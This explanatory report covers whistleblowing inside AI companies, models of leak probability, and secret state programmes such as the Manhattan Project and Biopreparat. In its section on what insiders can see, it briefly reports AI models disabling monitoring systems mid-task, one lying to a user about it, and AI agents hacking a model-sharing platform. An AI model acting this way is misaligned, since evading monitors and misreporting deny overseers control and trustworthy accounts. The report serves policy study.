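# Whistleblowing inside AI labs and how a single leak can constrain a secret project

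## What is whistleblowing in an AI company?

Whistleblowing happens when an insider reports conduct they believe is dangerous or unlawful to someone inside or outside the organisation who can act on it. In an AI company, the insider is often a researcher or engineer, and the conduct concerns how the company builds, tests or uses its AI models. A few firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable models, and their staff know a good deal that regulators and the public do not.

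Leaks and public resignations overlap with whistleblowing but are distinct from it. A leak is an unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, whatever its motive. An employee who sells a product plan to a rival is leaking, not whistleblowing. Whistleblowing doesn't require a leak, since an employee can take an alarming test result to the board. A public resignation means leaving an employer and stating the reasons openly, with or without revealing confidential facts. The press often fails to distinguish between these terms. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, a "whistleblower", although he became famous for a resignation post with a broad warning that AI could end humanity.

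### Five ways to raise an alarm

Internal dissent stays within the firm. By August 2026, Mikita Balesni, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues had written a proposal for AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning humans cannot read. Current reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and safety researchers read that "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. Balesni shared the proposal with colleagues and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times.

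A whistleblower can report to a regulator, a public body with the power to investigate. In July 2024 OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, that the company required staff to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025), a report by groups that campaign for such protections, presents the complaint as a case of AI staff making do with securities law.

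Contact with an outside evaluator is a newer route. Some companies let independent researchers examine their models and safety measures, and an embedded evaluator has access to systems and staff much like an employee's. Anthropic announced such an arrangement in autumn 2026 with METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks. At OpenAI, the safety researcher Tomek Korbak worked with METR on its inquiry into a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of the company's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He wrote to METR's contractor on OpenAI's chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI later fired Korbak, Balesni and a third researcher, Jasmine Wang. The researchers said they were fired for being outspoken about safety, while the company said they had mishandled sensitive information, as Huo reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment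 to safety* (2026).

When someone leaks to the press, the public may learn the fact but not who supplied it. On 1 September 2026, the technology site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused", and the company opened an investigation to find the source. The source's name and motive are both unknown, which is why the definition of a leak doesn't include motive.

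Coxon's departure is the clearest example of a public resignation. "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all," he wrote, in a post that drew more than 115 million views within days. Open letters are hard to classify under any of the five routes because management sometimes signs them too. More than 1,100 AI company employees signed a July 2026 letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, including Anthropic co-founders and Pachocki (Fortune, 2026).

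Wilson and colleagues sort disclosures more coarsely, by whether the recipient is the employer, a government body, or the public. The "public" category covers anyone outside the company and the relevant authorities, so an outside evaluator is in the same category as a newspaper unless the company has authorised the conversation. The scope of that authorisation can be disputed, as it was for Korbak.

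Whistleblowers often try several routes in turn. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020 across 15 industries. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last one outside it. The sample comes from lists of famous cases and contains only people whose reports got through, so it can't show how many concerns a manager resolved quietly or how many people gave up after the first attempt. Still, earlier research also found that whistleblowers tend to move from internal to external reporting.

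### What insiders can see

For some time before each release, only a company's own staff can use its best model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on this internal use, predicts that the world's most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them. Staff know how capable such a model is and what it is used for, but outsiders mostly don't. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes developers that increasingly rely on highly capable models for their own engineering and AI research, with no standard procedure for disclosing this.

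The gap may widen if companies don't release models that can do AI research. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view on this in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. These are the opinions of a small group, but they gave concrete reasons: a company that keeps such a model to itself may speed up its own research, and it can sell customers a weaker version in the meantime.

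Regulators have trouble overseeing models used only inside a company, even where rules exist. One gap that *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies is that a duty that begins when a company places a system "on the market" may not cover a model no customer uses. *AI Behind Closed Doors* reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that "deploy" could be read to include internal use in most of the more than 20 legal texts it considers. But under either reading, regulators can't apply a rule to a model they don't know exists.

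Insiders also see the raw results of safety tests, including the failures, before anyone decides what to publish. They see security lapses, such as weak protection against model theft or a model escaping its controls. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, OpenAI has disclosed two instances in which its models disabled monitoring systems mid-task, and in one of them Astra reportedly lied to the user about it. The public knows about these instances because OpenAI chose to disclose them, but staff with access to the logs would have known anyway.

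Whistleblowers can also reveal whether a company keeps its published safety commitments, since it takes an insider to say whether a promised test took place. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, written in June 2024, relays a claim from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of the model GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time, and readers had no way to check who was right.

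Still, an employee may see only part of what a company is doing. At least 90% of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers were insiders, and roughly four in five of those were executives or mid-level staff, whose positions let them see beyond their own work. (The SEC's own figure for insiders among its whistleblowers is lower, at 62%.) Wilson and colleagues describe workers at the aircraft maker Boeing who had each seen safety hazards but didn't know about one another, so they could not put together a full account of the company's negligence. An AI researcher who knows of one worrying test result may be in the same position.

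### Why AI differs from ordinary corporate fraud

A typical fraud has already begun to cause harm, breaks a statute and can be proved from the accounts. Fraud was the most common wrongdoing in Beri and Baker's sample, at 23% of cases. Across the whole sample, the wrongdoing was ongoing in 80% of cases, and at least 90% of the whistleblowers knew its general scope and nature.

An AI insider often has much less to point to, because the harm they fear may not have happened yet. Someone who thinks the next model will be able to deceive its overseers can't name a victim, and there will never be one if the warning works. Safety engineers in other industries face this problem too, but an aircraft mechanic can at least cite a written standard the company has breached.

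The conduct that a whistleblower reports may also be legal. Wilson and colleagues wrote in June 2025, before California and New York passed their laws on frontier AI, that no US law specifically governed the development of dangerous AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggested that lawmakers consider protecting a broader range of reports made in "good faith", an idea it took from cybersecurity.

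The danger can also be a matter of expert judgement, as in the dispute over Astra. OpenAI's research leaders say that they, like the researchers the company fired, think humans should remain able to monitor frontier models. Pachocki said he worried about a race towards models that nobody can monitor, in the same post that called the press report confused. People who share a goal can still disagree about whether a particular design endangers it, and no document settles the matter as a forged invoice would in a fraud case. Beri and Baker expect would-be whistleblowers to struggle to judge whether they have reasonable cause to report, since they may have to call a system high-risk before anyone has used it. They suggest an official body to advise such people.

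In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Platformer was sympathetic but complained that people who sign such letters don't connect their alarm to any product or decision, so readers find in them whatever they already believed. The complaint is fair, but the signatories' answer was that their contracts forbade them to say more.

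### Contracts, shares and the price of speaking

A confidentiality agreement binds an employee not to reveal the company's information. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the employer, so it can silence even a former employee who has no secrets to tell. Vested equity is company shares, or units that represent shares, that an employee has already earned. Employees earn unvested equity only if they stay, which ordinarily discourages them from leaving. The company can also use vested equity to pressure employees if it can threaten to take it back.

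Departing OpenAI employees felt pressured to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep equity they had already earned. The company has since dropped the requirement. Wilson and colleagues credit the "Right to Warn" letter, but the timing suggests otherwise. On the day the letter appeared, Platformer noted that OpenAI had already said it was removing some of the more onerous language, after the news site Vox reported on it the month before.

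These terms put more pressure on AI staff than similar terms would on most workers, partly because the sums are so large. Platformer put OpenAI employees' equity in the millions of dollars. Beri and Baker add that whistleblowers at top developers may be sacrificing lucrative careers, and that the social consequences are also serious because the field is small. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers in their sample faced retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or other harm inflicted because they reported a concern. The sample consists of famous cases, so the rate among all whistleblowers may differ.

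Uncertainty about what their contracts allow also discourages some employees from reporting concerns. One AI employee, in an anonymous survey that Wilson and colleagues quote, knew of no government channel for whistleblowers and believed that using one would have breached the confidentiality agreement. The quotation comes from a group that campaigns for more whistleblower protection, and it doesn't show how common this belief is.

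Equity also affects whether people believe a warning, because talk of world-ending power can sound like advertising when the speaker owns shares. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and by his account its shares begin to vest at six, so he could say he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Most of his colleagues would have to give up shares worth a fortune to say the same.

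The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the usual vocabulary for this choice in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Members of an organisation that is going wrong can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that makes them try voice before exit. Leaders take voice more seriously when they know that members can still leave. Hirschman worried that easy exit drains an organisation of the people who would have complained most. He also saw that loyalty can turn into silence. For example, American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War stayed in office because they believed they could do more good from inside. Balesni's proposal was an example of voice. Coxon combined exit with voice, which non-disparagement clauses exist to prevent by barring people who leave from criticising the organisation.

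### What counts as a secret project

In this report, a secret project is AI development whose existence or dangerous features its leaders hide from the people who could stop it. This excludes ordinary commercial secrecy, such as when a company guards a model's design from competitors but shows it to a regulator with power over the project. In practice, the distinction isn't always clear. Anthropic's agreement with METR excludes model architectures, the internal designs of the models, on the grounds that they carry a high risk of leaking, but a model's design can be what makes it hard to monitor. Intellectual property law can shut out the public in the same way, which is the main reason *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives for paying more attention to whistleblowers.

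The definition covers two different situations. In a wholly hidden project, outsiders don't know the work is happening, and an insider can badly damage the secrecy by revealing that the project exists. The more likely case at present is a known company that hides one dangerous part of its work, such as a failed safety test or a model far stronger than the one it sells. Journalists and officials already watch such a company and know whom to ask. But the insider has to convince them of something technical while the company, which has its own experts, denies it. The insider may need documents to do that.

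Leaders who want to keep either kind of secret can use compartmentalisation, giving each worker only the information their task needs. The time, money and talent the project loses as a result are its secrecy cost. A deterrent effect occurs when managers behave differently because they expect staff to disclose what they do. Staff may also stay silent because they expect punishment for speaking, which is called a chilling effect. Korbak said after his dismissal that former colleagues were "afraid to talk to third parties now"; OpenAI maintains that it did not fire anyone for raising safety concerns.

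## How could one leak constrain a secret project?

The prospect of a leak can restrain a secret project even if nobody leaks. When any employee could expose the work, its leaders have to consider what they could defend in public, whom they can trust and how much secrecy is practical. *Snowdenizing UFAI*, a post on the AI-risk forum LessWrong, applied this idea to AI after Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed the agency's mass surveillance in 2013. "UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI, a powerful system whose goals conflict with human welfare.

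### How suspicion slows a project

The post describes a hypothetical government or company that secretly builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work humans do, without making it safe. Managers would probably ignore staff who objected internally, so the post proposes a pledge in which AI researchers would promise to fight unsafe development through internal channels, with outside allies or by going public. The benefit would come from "the atmosphere of potential leaks", because managers could no longer assume that their researchers would keep every secret.

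A leak constrains a secret project mostly through the bureaucratic precautions it prompts. By the author's account, US intelligence agencies responded to Snowden's leaks by requiring two people to open sensitive files together. They probably also tightened their vetting and so turned away otherwise suitable candidates. These precautions slow down everyone, including the great majority of staff who would never leak anything.

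This is an argument by analogy, and the author doesn't measure how much the NSA slowed down. One commenter thought project leaders had little to fear. About 5 million Americans held high security clearances, and the commenter could think of perhaps 10 or 20 leaks on ethical grounds in two decades. Twenty leaks in 20 years would be one a year among 5 million people. That rate understates the risk to any particular project, since most people with a clearance never see anything worth leaking. The commenter was also guessing at the number of leaks. The reply in the thread was "Maybe they shouldn't worry, but they always do." If so, secrecy could hamper projects much more than the real frequency of leaks would justify. Research on companies can show whether managers do react this way better than one anecdote about the NSA can.

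Julian Assange had made a similar argument around the time he co-founded WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents. *Conspiracy as Governance* (Assange, 2006) treats an authoritarian government as a conspiracy, a network of people who have to share information in order to plan. It argues that opponents can weaken the conspiracy by restricting or distorting that information, because conspirators who plan badly can't defend themselves against the enemies they make. In a December 2006 blog note, quoted in History of Information's *Wikileaks Manifesto*, Assange argued that leaks frighten the leaders of a secretive or unjust organisation, who respond by cutting back internal communication. He called the resulting loss a "secrecy tax", which is one part of a project's secrecy cost.

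Assange thought leaks would do more damage to an organisation the more secretive or unjust it was. If so, leaks would do the most harm to the worst organisations even if leakers chose their targets carelessly. I doubt that this carries over to AI, because responsible developers also have to keep secrets. A company that protects its models from thieves needs many of the same precautions as one that hides a failed safety test. *Snowdenizing UFAI* instead proposes that researchers use their judgement to expose unsafe projects and protect safer ones. A writer at Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, questioned whether the public gains when a state can't deliberate discreetly, and doubted that leaks would prevent it from doing so anyway.

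Assange's theory has a further problem when applied to AI. He wanted conspiracies to think less well so that they would lose power. An AI project weakened in this way may move more slowly, but it may also miss a danger that a better-informed team would have caught.

### Four routes to restraint

The most obvious route is outside intervention. An insider tells a regulator, legislature, court or newspaper, and someone with power over the project stops or changes it. This usually requires an actual disclosure, though leaders may act early to avoid it. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, worked hard to hide it from Congress, partly because they feared Congress would cut off its funding.

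Leaders may also avoid decisions they couldn't defend in public. A manager who expects an email to appear in the press may run a safety test they would otherwise have skipped. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests in the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that company heads publicly promise not to develop AGI in secret. This would make a leak more damaging, since outsiders could recognise a broken promise without judging a technical dispute about danger. But fear of publicity can also lead managers to stop writing things down or to avoid tests that might produce embarrassing results.

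Precautions against leaks can slow a secret project even if every employee is loyal, as long as the leaders aren't sure of it. Two-person access, separate teams and long background checks all take time, and one team may work on a problem that another has already solved but isn't allowed to discuss.

Finally, staff may leave or refuse to join, which carries less legal risk than leaking because they don't have to reveal anything. *Snowdenizing UFAI* suggests that a project would have fewer people to recruit from if leading researchers openly opposed unsafe work. The commenters disagreed about the historical record. The Manhattan Project easily attracted leading physicists, many of whom had strong ethical convictions, because of the war against Hitler. One reply speculated that the project might have gone more slowly if physicists had made opposition to atomic weapons a norm in the 1930s. Another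 commenter thought that tyrants have always found enough professionals willing to help. Refusal is most effective when only a few people can do the work, so it becomes less effective as the necessary skills spread.

Leaders often can't weaken one of these routes without strengthening another. Compartmentalisation, for instance, means fewer people could leak, but it increases the burden of secrecy. A simple model shows how this trade-off works.

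### The chance that somebody leaks

Suppose that N people know the secret and each has the same chance, p, of leaking it in a given year. Suppose also that each person decides independently. The chance that one person stays silent is 1 − p, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

| People who know | P if p = 1% | P if p = 0.1% |
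|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% |

If 100 people each have a 99% chance of keeping a secret for a year, it will probably leak within that year. Keeping the secret for longer raises the risk in the same way as adding people. If 100 people each have a 0.1% yearly chance of leaking, the chance of a leak over ten years is 63.2%, the same as for 1,000 such people in one year.

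Leaders will compare this risk with what they hope to gain. In an invented example, a project is worth B if it stays hidden and loses L if the secret comes out. It also pays a secrecy cost, C, in either case. Its expected value is (1 − P)B − PL − C, which is positive only if:

P < (B − C) / (B + L)

Let B be 100, L be 100 and C be 10, in whatever unit the leaders care about. The project is worth starting if the chance of a leak is below 45%. If p is 1%, at most 59 people can know about it for a year. If a tougher penalty doubles L to 200, the threshold falls to 30% and the maximum number of people falls to 35. Burdensome security rules that raise C from 10 to 40 while L stays at 100 have the same effect.

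The example also shows that deterrence is weak when a project is short. If the leaders need only six months of secrecy, the limit rises from 59 people to 118. Kokotajlo guesses that a leading company typically has a new capability for three to nine months before telling the public. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to try to keep the secret for longer.

The other case is a very large prize. If B is 1,000 and the other numbers don't change, the leaders will accept a 90% chance of exposure and can let in 229 people. Someone who believes that AGI will decide who runs the world may set B even higher. The threat of a leak may therefore have the least influence on the leaders who take AGI most seriously, unless they also expect to lose everything if exposed.

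Instead of abandoning a project, leaders who fear a leak can run a smaller version, finish sooner or drop the part that would look worst in a newspaper. I expect most of the deterrent effect to take these forms, which are harder for outsiders to notice than a cancelled project.

### What exposed conspiracies reveal about p

The 1% figure is invented, and the results depend heavily on it. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) is the best-known attempt to estimate the real number. Its author, David Robert Grimes, then at the University of Oxford, wanted to show that claims such as a faked moon landing are implausible because too many people would have had to keep quiet.

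His model starts from the same yearly P. He treats it as a rate of exposure, so that if the number of people in the know stays constant, the chance of exposure within t years is:

1 − e^(−Pt)

This gives nearly the same answer as the simpler formula for small groups, but a lower one for very large groups. P can't exceed 1, which caps the chance of exposure in the first year at 63%, however many people know. The cap makes exposure look less likely, so it doesn't undermine Grimes's conclusion that huge conspiracies fail.

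To estimate p, Grimes used three scandals that insiders had exposed: the NSA's internet surveillance programme PRISM, which Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis and withheld effective treatment; and the FBI laboratory's use of unsound forensic methods. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each scandal came out, and calculated the lowest p consistent with that.

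| Case | People assumed to know | Years hidden | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest of these values in his main results. With that value, a conspiracy can include at most about 2,500 people if its risk of exposure is to stay below 5% over five years, or 1,257 over ten. The FBI value would reduce the five-year limit to 42 people.

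The paper contained a mathematical error. Within days, readers were discussing its "flawed equations" (PLOS ONE, *Reader Comments*, 2016). Richard Tol pointed out that the statistician David Cox had published models in 1972 for probabilities that change over time. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) conceded that his equation fails when the number of conspirators changes, because he had multiplied the time elapsed by the current rate of exposure instead of adding up the rate over the whole period. Some of his curves therefore showed the chance of exposure falling as conspirators died, which is impossible because a secret can't become unexposed. The correction raised one of his limits for a single past event from around 650 participants to 1,328 within ten years. The error did not affect his main results, which assumed a constant number of conspirators.

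The inputs are a bigger problem, and one reader called them "completely unsupportable". Grimes used only conspiracies that came to light. If many others have stayed hidden, the typical p is lower than his cases suggest, and nobody knows how many have. He acknowledged this bias but argued that his other choices more than made up for it. For example, he counted the NSA's entire staff for PRISM, although far fewer people would have known about the programme. If only 300 had known, the same calculation would put p at 409 in a million, a hundred times his estimate.

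The philosopher Kurtis Hagen makes the most thorough case against Grimes's model in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). He objects that we can infer very little from an institution's size about how many of its members know a given secret. He thinks a moon-landing hoax might have needed a few hundred people in a position to leak the truth, whereas Grimes counted 411,000 NASA employees. He also disputes Grimes's figure of 25 years for Tuskegee. Grimes counts from 1947, on the grounds that the study became unethical once doctors knew penicillin worked. But the doctors had deceived the men since the study began in 1932, and the secret lasted 40 years. Using 40 years would lower Grimes's estimate for that case to about 2.6 in a million.

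I think Hagen is right that these data can't establish p even to within a factor of ten. Counting only exposed conspiracies raises the estimate, counting whole institutions lowers it, and nobody knows which error is larger. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) reuses Grimes's lowest estimate from 2016, so it isn't an independent check.

Even so, the numbers show how much the risk of a leak from a secret AI project depends on the project's size. If 50 people know about it for a year, the chance of a leak is 0.02% using Grimes's lowest p, 1.2% using his FBI figure, and 39.5% using the invented 1%. His own estimates suggest that a small group can keep a secret for years, although people cite him to show that someone always talks. He makes a similar point himself, that lasting secrecy probably owes more to keeping numbers low than to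 unusually discreet conspirators.

### What the formula leaves out

Colleagues don't decide independently, because they have the same managers, sign similar contracts and hear about the same scandals. If 100 people each have a p of 1% and act independently, the chance of a leak is 63.4%. Suppose instead that nobody would leak in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth a shocking event raises everyone's p to 10%. The average p is still 1%, but the chance of a leak in any given year is only about 10%. When the same pressures keep everyone quiet, a large staff offers much less protection than the formula suggests.

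People also differ in how willing they are to leak. An average 1% chance of leaking could mean that one person in a hundred is certain to leak and the rest never will. In that case, the secret will come out unless leaders find that person. Leaders therefore have more to gain from identifying a few determined dissenters than from making everyone slightly more loyal.

N is the number of people who understand enough to recognise the danger and can show it to others. It may be far smaller than the project's headcount. Hagen quotes the philosopher M Dentith, who notes that people can take part in a conspiracy without realising it, and compartmentalisation works by creating more such people. But Dentith also observes that the men who exposed Grimes's three scandals had not been conspirators and found out while working in or for the institution. An AI company hiding a project therefore has to worry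 about people outside the team, such as an engineer who notices that a large share of the company's computers is being used for work nobody will explain.

A leak also has to convince people. Grimes assumes that one leak is enough to expose a conspiracy, but Hagen argues that this is often false. Insiders had described NSA surveillance before Snowden, but he had documents to prove it. A group of Black professionals, including a Public Health Service employee, sent an editorial condemning the Tuskegee study to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and nothing came of it. Some of Hagen's other examples, such as supposed confessions to the assassination of President Kennedy, are weaker because people may have rightly rejected the confessions as false. The cases that later proved true are enough to support his argument.

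If only one leak in ten convinces anyone who matters, a p of 1% has the effect of a p of 0.1%. For 100 people, the yearly chance of a damaging leak then falls from 63.4% to 9.5%. AI insiders may find it especially hard to convince anyone because their evidence is often technical.

Even a credible leak may come too late. Hagen borrows a point from another philosopher, David Coady, that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy and can succeed before anyone exposes them. A leak may do little to constrain a project that has already built AGI.

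### Why a secret project might tell the President

The model also assumes that someone is able and willing to act on a leak. Kokotajlo's essay for the AI Futures Project describes how leaders might prevent anyone from acting on one. He argues that even in the extreme case where the leaders of an AGI project are megalomaniacs working against humanity's interests, they would want to bring in the White House.

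He reasons that a President who knows nothing about the project might be alarmed by a whistleblower and shut it down. The leaders can prevent this by going to the President first and saying that the technology is dangerous and powerful, that China must not get it, and that they need help with security. When an employee later speaks out, the President's first thought will be that the employee is a traitor.

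Kokotajlo adds in a footnote that the White House could also help prevent whistleblowing, and could suppress or discredit any that occurred. He thinks probably no other part of the government could close the project without the President's approval. The President would not be a good judge of the project's safety, since he would lack the technical expertise and would hesitate to consult many outside experts because any of them might leak.

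In the earlier example, an allied President reduces L, perhaps to nothing, and may let the project keep most of B after the secret comes out. If the leaders no longer lose anything from exposure, the size of P doesn't matter to them.

The argument is plausible, but to get this protection the leaders would have to share control with a politician who has his own aims and could still turn against them. The threat of a whistleblower would therefore change their behaviour a good deal without making the AI any safer. The protection would also last only as long as the President's support, which a scandal or an election could end.

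Who receives a leak also matters. Kokotajlo points out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. A spy who passes information to a rival government breaches the project's secrecy without giving anyone at home the chance to restrain it.

### Hiring for loyalty

A commenter on *Snowdenizing UFAI* raised a serious objection to the pledge: not every researcher would sign it, so a government project would hire those who hadn't, or those who would credibly agree to break it for national security. The pledge would mainly leave the project with fewer people who care about safety. Another commenter remarked that organisations worried about leaks would be the pledge's biggest supporters, because it would show them whom to avoid, and suggested that people outside the field pledge money to anyone who suffers for exposing the risks of AGI. I prefer this version because it makes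 the consequences of leaking less severe for every employee without identifying any of them in advance.

But loyalty and small teams are expensive. In the invented example, B and L are 100, C is 10 and p is 1%. If 30 people know the secret, the chance of a leak in a year is 26% and the project's expected value is 38. If stricter hiring halves p but raises the secrecy cost to 30, the chance of a leak falls to 14% and the expected value rises to 42. The managers are right to hire more strictly, but the project would be worth 100 without the risk of leaks or the cost of secrecy. With a team of 20, the same precautions would lower the expected value from 54 to 51, so the managers would do better to accept the higher risk.

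The threat of a leak therefore hurts the project however its managers respond. But 42 is still more than zero, so the project will go ahead even though it is worth less. The loss is largest if the people managers exclude are hard to replace. *Snowdenizing UFAI* assumes that only a handful of researchers are good enough to build AGI, though a reply in the thread concedes that ordinary scientists will eventually be able to do it. Kokotajlo expects AGI itself to reduce the number of people needed for further research, which would reduce the loss from keeping the team small and loyal.

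If managers screen out people who worry about safety, they also lose the employees most likely to notice a dangerous result, not just those most likely to leak one. Kokotajlo predicts that only a few dozen people would be responsible for making sure that a secret AGI could be trusted. The fear of leaks might therefore make a project only a little slower but considerably more dangerous. This seems to me the most worrying version of the objection, and pointing out that screening for loyalty slows a project doesn't answer it.

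Some commenters doubted that slowing a project down would help at all. One argued that if someone leaked word of an AI project backed by a superpower, the government would probably speed it up and hide it better. Others, in the *Snowdenizing UFAI* thread, warned that exposing one unsafe project might inspire others, and that anyone powerful enough to start one was unlikely to give it up because of a leak or burdensome precautions. A country whose researchers rarely leak would also be less burdened by secrecy than its rivals and could overtake them.

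Kokotajlo used to share the worry that openness would intensify a race. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out about an American AGI project whether or not the American public does. If he's right, a leak about what a system can do, or about the evidence that it is safe, gives competitors little they don't already have. A leak of the model itself would be different, and he doesn't want terrorists to get one.

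## What happened when insiders exposed secret state programmes?

Four government programmes suggest what can happen when an insider talks. The Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from the American public but not from Soviet spies. Biopreparat was the supposedly civilian arm of the Soviet biological weapons programme. The other two are Israel's nuclear arsenal, which the technician Mordechai Vanunu described to a British newspaper in 1986, and the NSA surveillance that Snowden revealed in 2013.

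| Programme | How many knew | How long the secret held | Who disclosed it | Were they believed? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About 500,000 workers, few of whom knew its purpose | About three years from the public; Soviet intelligence knew from the start | Soviet spies, including Klaus Fuchs | Yes, in Moscow | The US built and used the bomb |
| Biopreparat | About 25,000 employees, few of whom saw the whole | About 16 years | Vladimir Pasechnik (1989), Ken Alibek (1992) | Cautiously at first | Some civilian sites changed; military sites stayed closed |
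| Israel's nuclear programme | Unclear | Over 20 years without a detailed public account, though other governments knew | Mordechai Vanunu (1986) | Largely | It continued |
| NSA surveillance | Unclear; the agency had about 30,000 staff | About 12 years for phone records, 6 for PRISM | Edward Snowden (2013) | Yes, almost at once | Bulk collection of phone records ended; PRISM continued |

### A secret from Congress but not from Stalin

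The Manhattan Project had 125,310 employees at its peak in 1944. Wellerstein (2013) estimates in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* that staff turnover was so high that about half a million people worked on the bomb before the end of the war. Very few of them could have revealed the secret. Many learned what they had been working on from radio reports of Hiroshima, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, employed a couple of thousand people at most. Calculating the probability of a leak from the total number of employees would therefore badly overstate the risk.

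Small leaks from the Manhattan Project were common. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) recounts that security officers handled more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people. Most seem to have been accidents. In 1943, several Protestant clergymen in the South preached about the energy inside uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The project's official history credited secrecy largely to patriotism and loyalty to the men fighting, rather than to the threat of punishment. It would be hard to inspire the same discretion in a secret peacetime project.

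In 1944 congressional leaders hid $800 million for the atomic bomb in a spending bill, under the phrase "expediting production". Only seven or eight members of Congress knew, according to the reporter Catie Edmondson in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. One of them apparently told a journalist. Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, saw them talking and told the journalist that a good American wouldn't write about it, and the journalist didn't.

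Harry Truman, then a senator investigating government waste, had questions about the Manhattan Project's spending. The Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, persuaded him to drop them, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. In a War Department memo, Patterson (1945) described "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress over the size and cost of a project about which members could officially learn nothing. Congressman Albert Engel, who often turned up at military sites to look for waste, repeatedly asked to see the Oak Ridge plant but got in only after Truman had become President. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later claimed that the visitors were so impressed they asked whether he needed more money, though Edmondson warns against taking everything Groves said at face value.

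Soviet intelligence had much better access. It first heard of British and American plans for a bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the Manhattan Project formally existed, according to the US Department of Energy's history *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (OSTI, 1995). The secrecy also gave the project away, because Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that British and American scientists had suddenly stopped publishing on nuclear fission. In April 1942 he wrote to warn Stalin.

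Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass spied at Los Alamos at the same time without knowing about one another. Most of the Soviet Union's sources volunteered out of political conviction rather than for money, and together they probably brought forward the first Soviet bomb by at least 12 to 18 months. Officials knew so little of this that the project's internal history, written in 1944, reported that they had prevented any substantial loss of information (Aftergood, 2014, *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*). A leak can deter managers only if they know about it, so these leaks could not deter the officials running the project.

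Some Manhattan Project scientists objected to how the government planned to use the atomic bomb, but they kept their protest inside the project. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and dozens of colleagues signed a petition to Truman and sent it through official channels, but it did not reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima. Truman himself ended the secrecy by announcing the attack.

### How one defector led to inspections

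The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and set up Biopreparat the following year to go on developing them behind a civilian front. According to *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (Urban, 1993), it had 25,000 employees in the 1980s. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) explains that Soviet officials classified the weapons programme more highly than nuclear weapons because it was illegal, and let very few people know about it. Even Biopreparat's managers didn't know how leaders had decided to create it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, told Urban that he worked out the purpose of the work from top-secret documents but learned that it broke a treaty only after he defected.

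Western governments had long been suspicious. In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed 68 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. British and American agencies had gathered considerable intelligence by the mid-1980s, but only Pasechnik's defection to Britain in late 1989 got the attention of the two countries' leaders, according to Kelly (2002) in *Verification Yearbook 2002*. David Kelly was a British weapons inspector who took part in all the visits that followed. Few people in the West had heard of Pasechnik, and officials at first treated his information with caution, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001).

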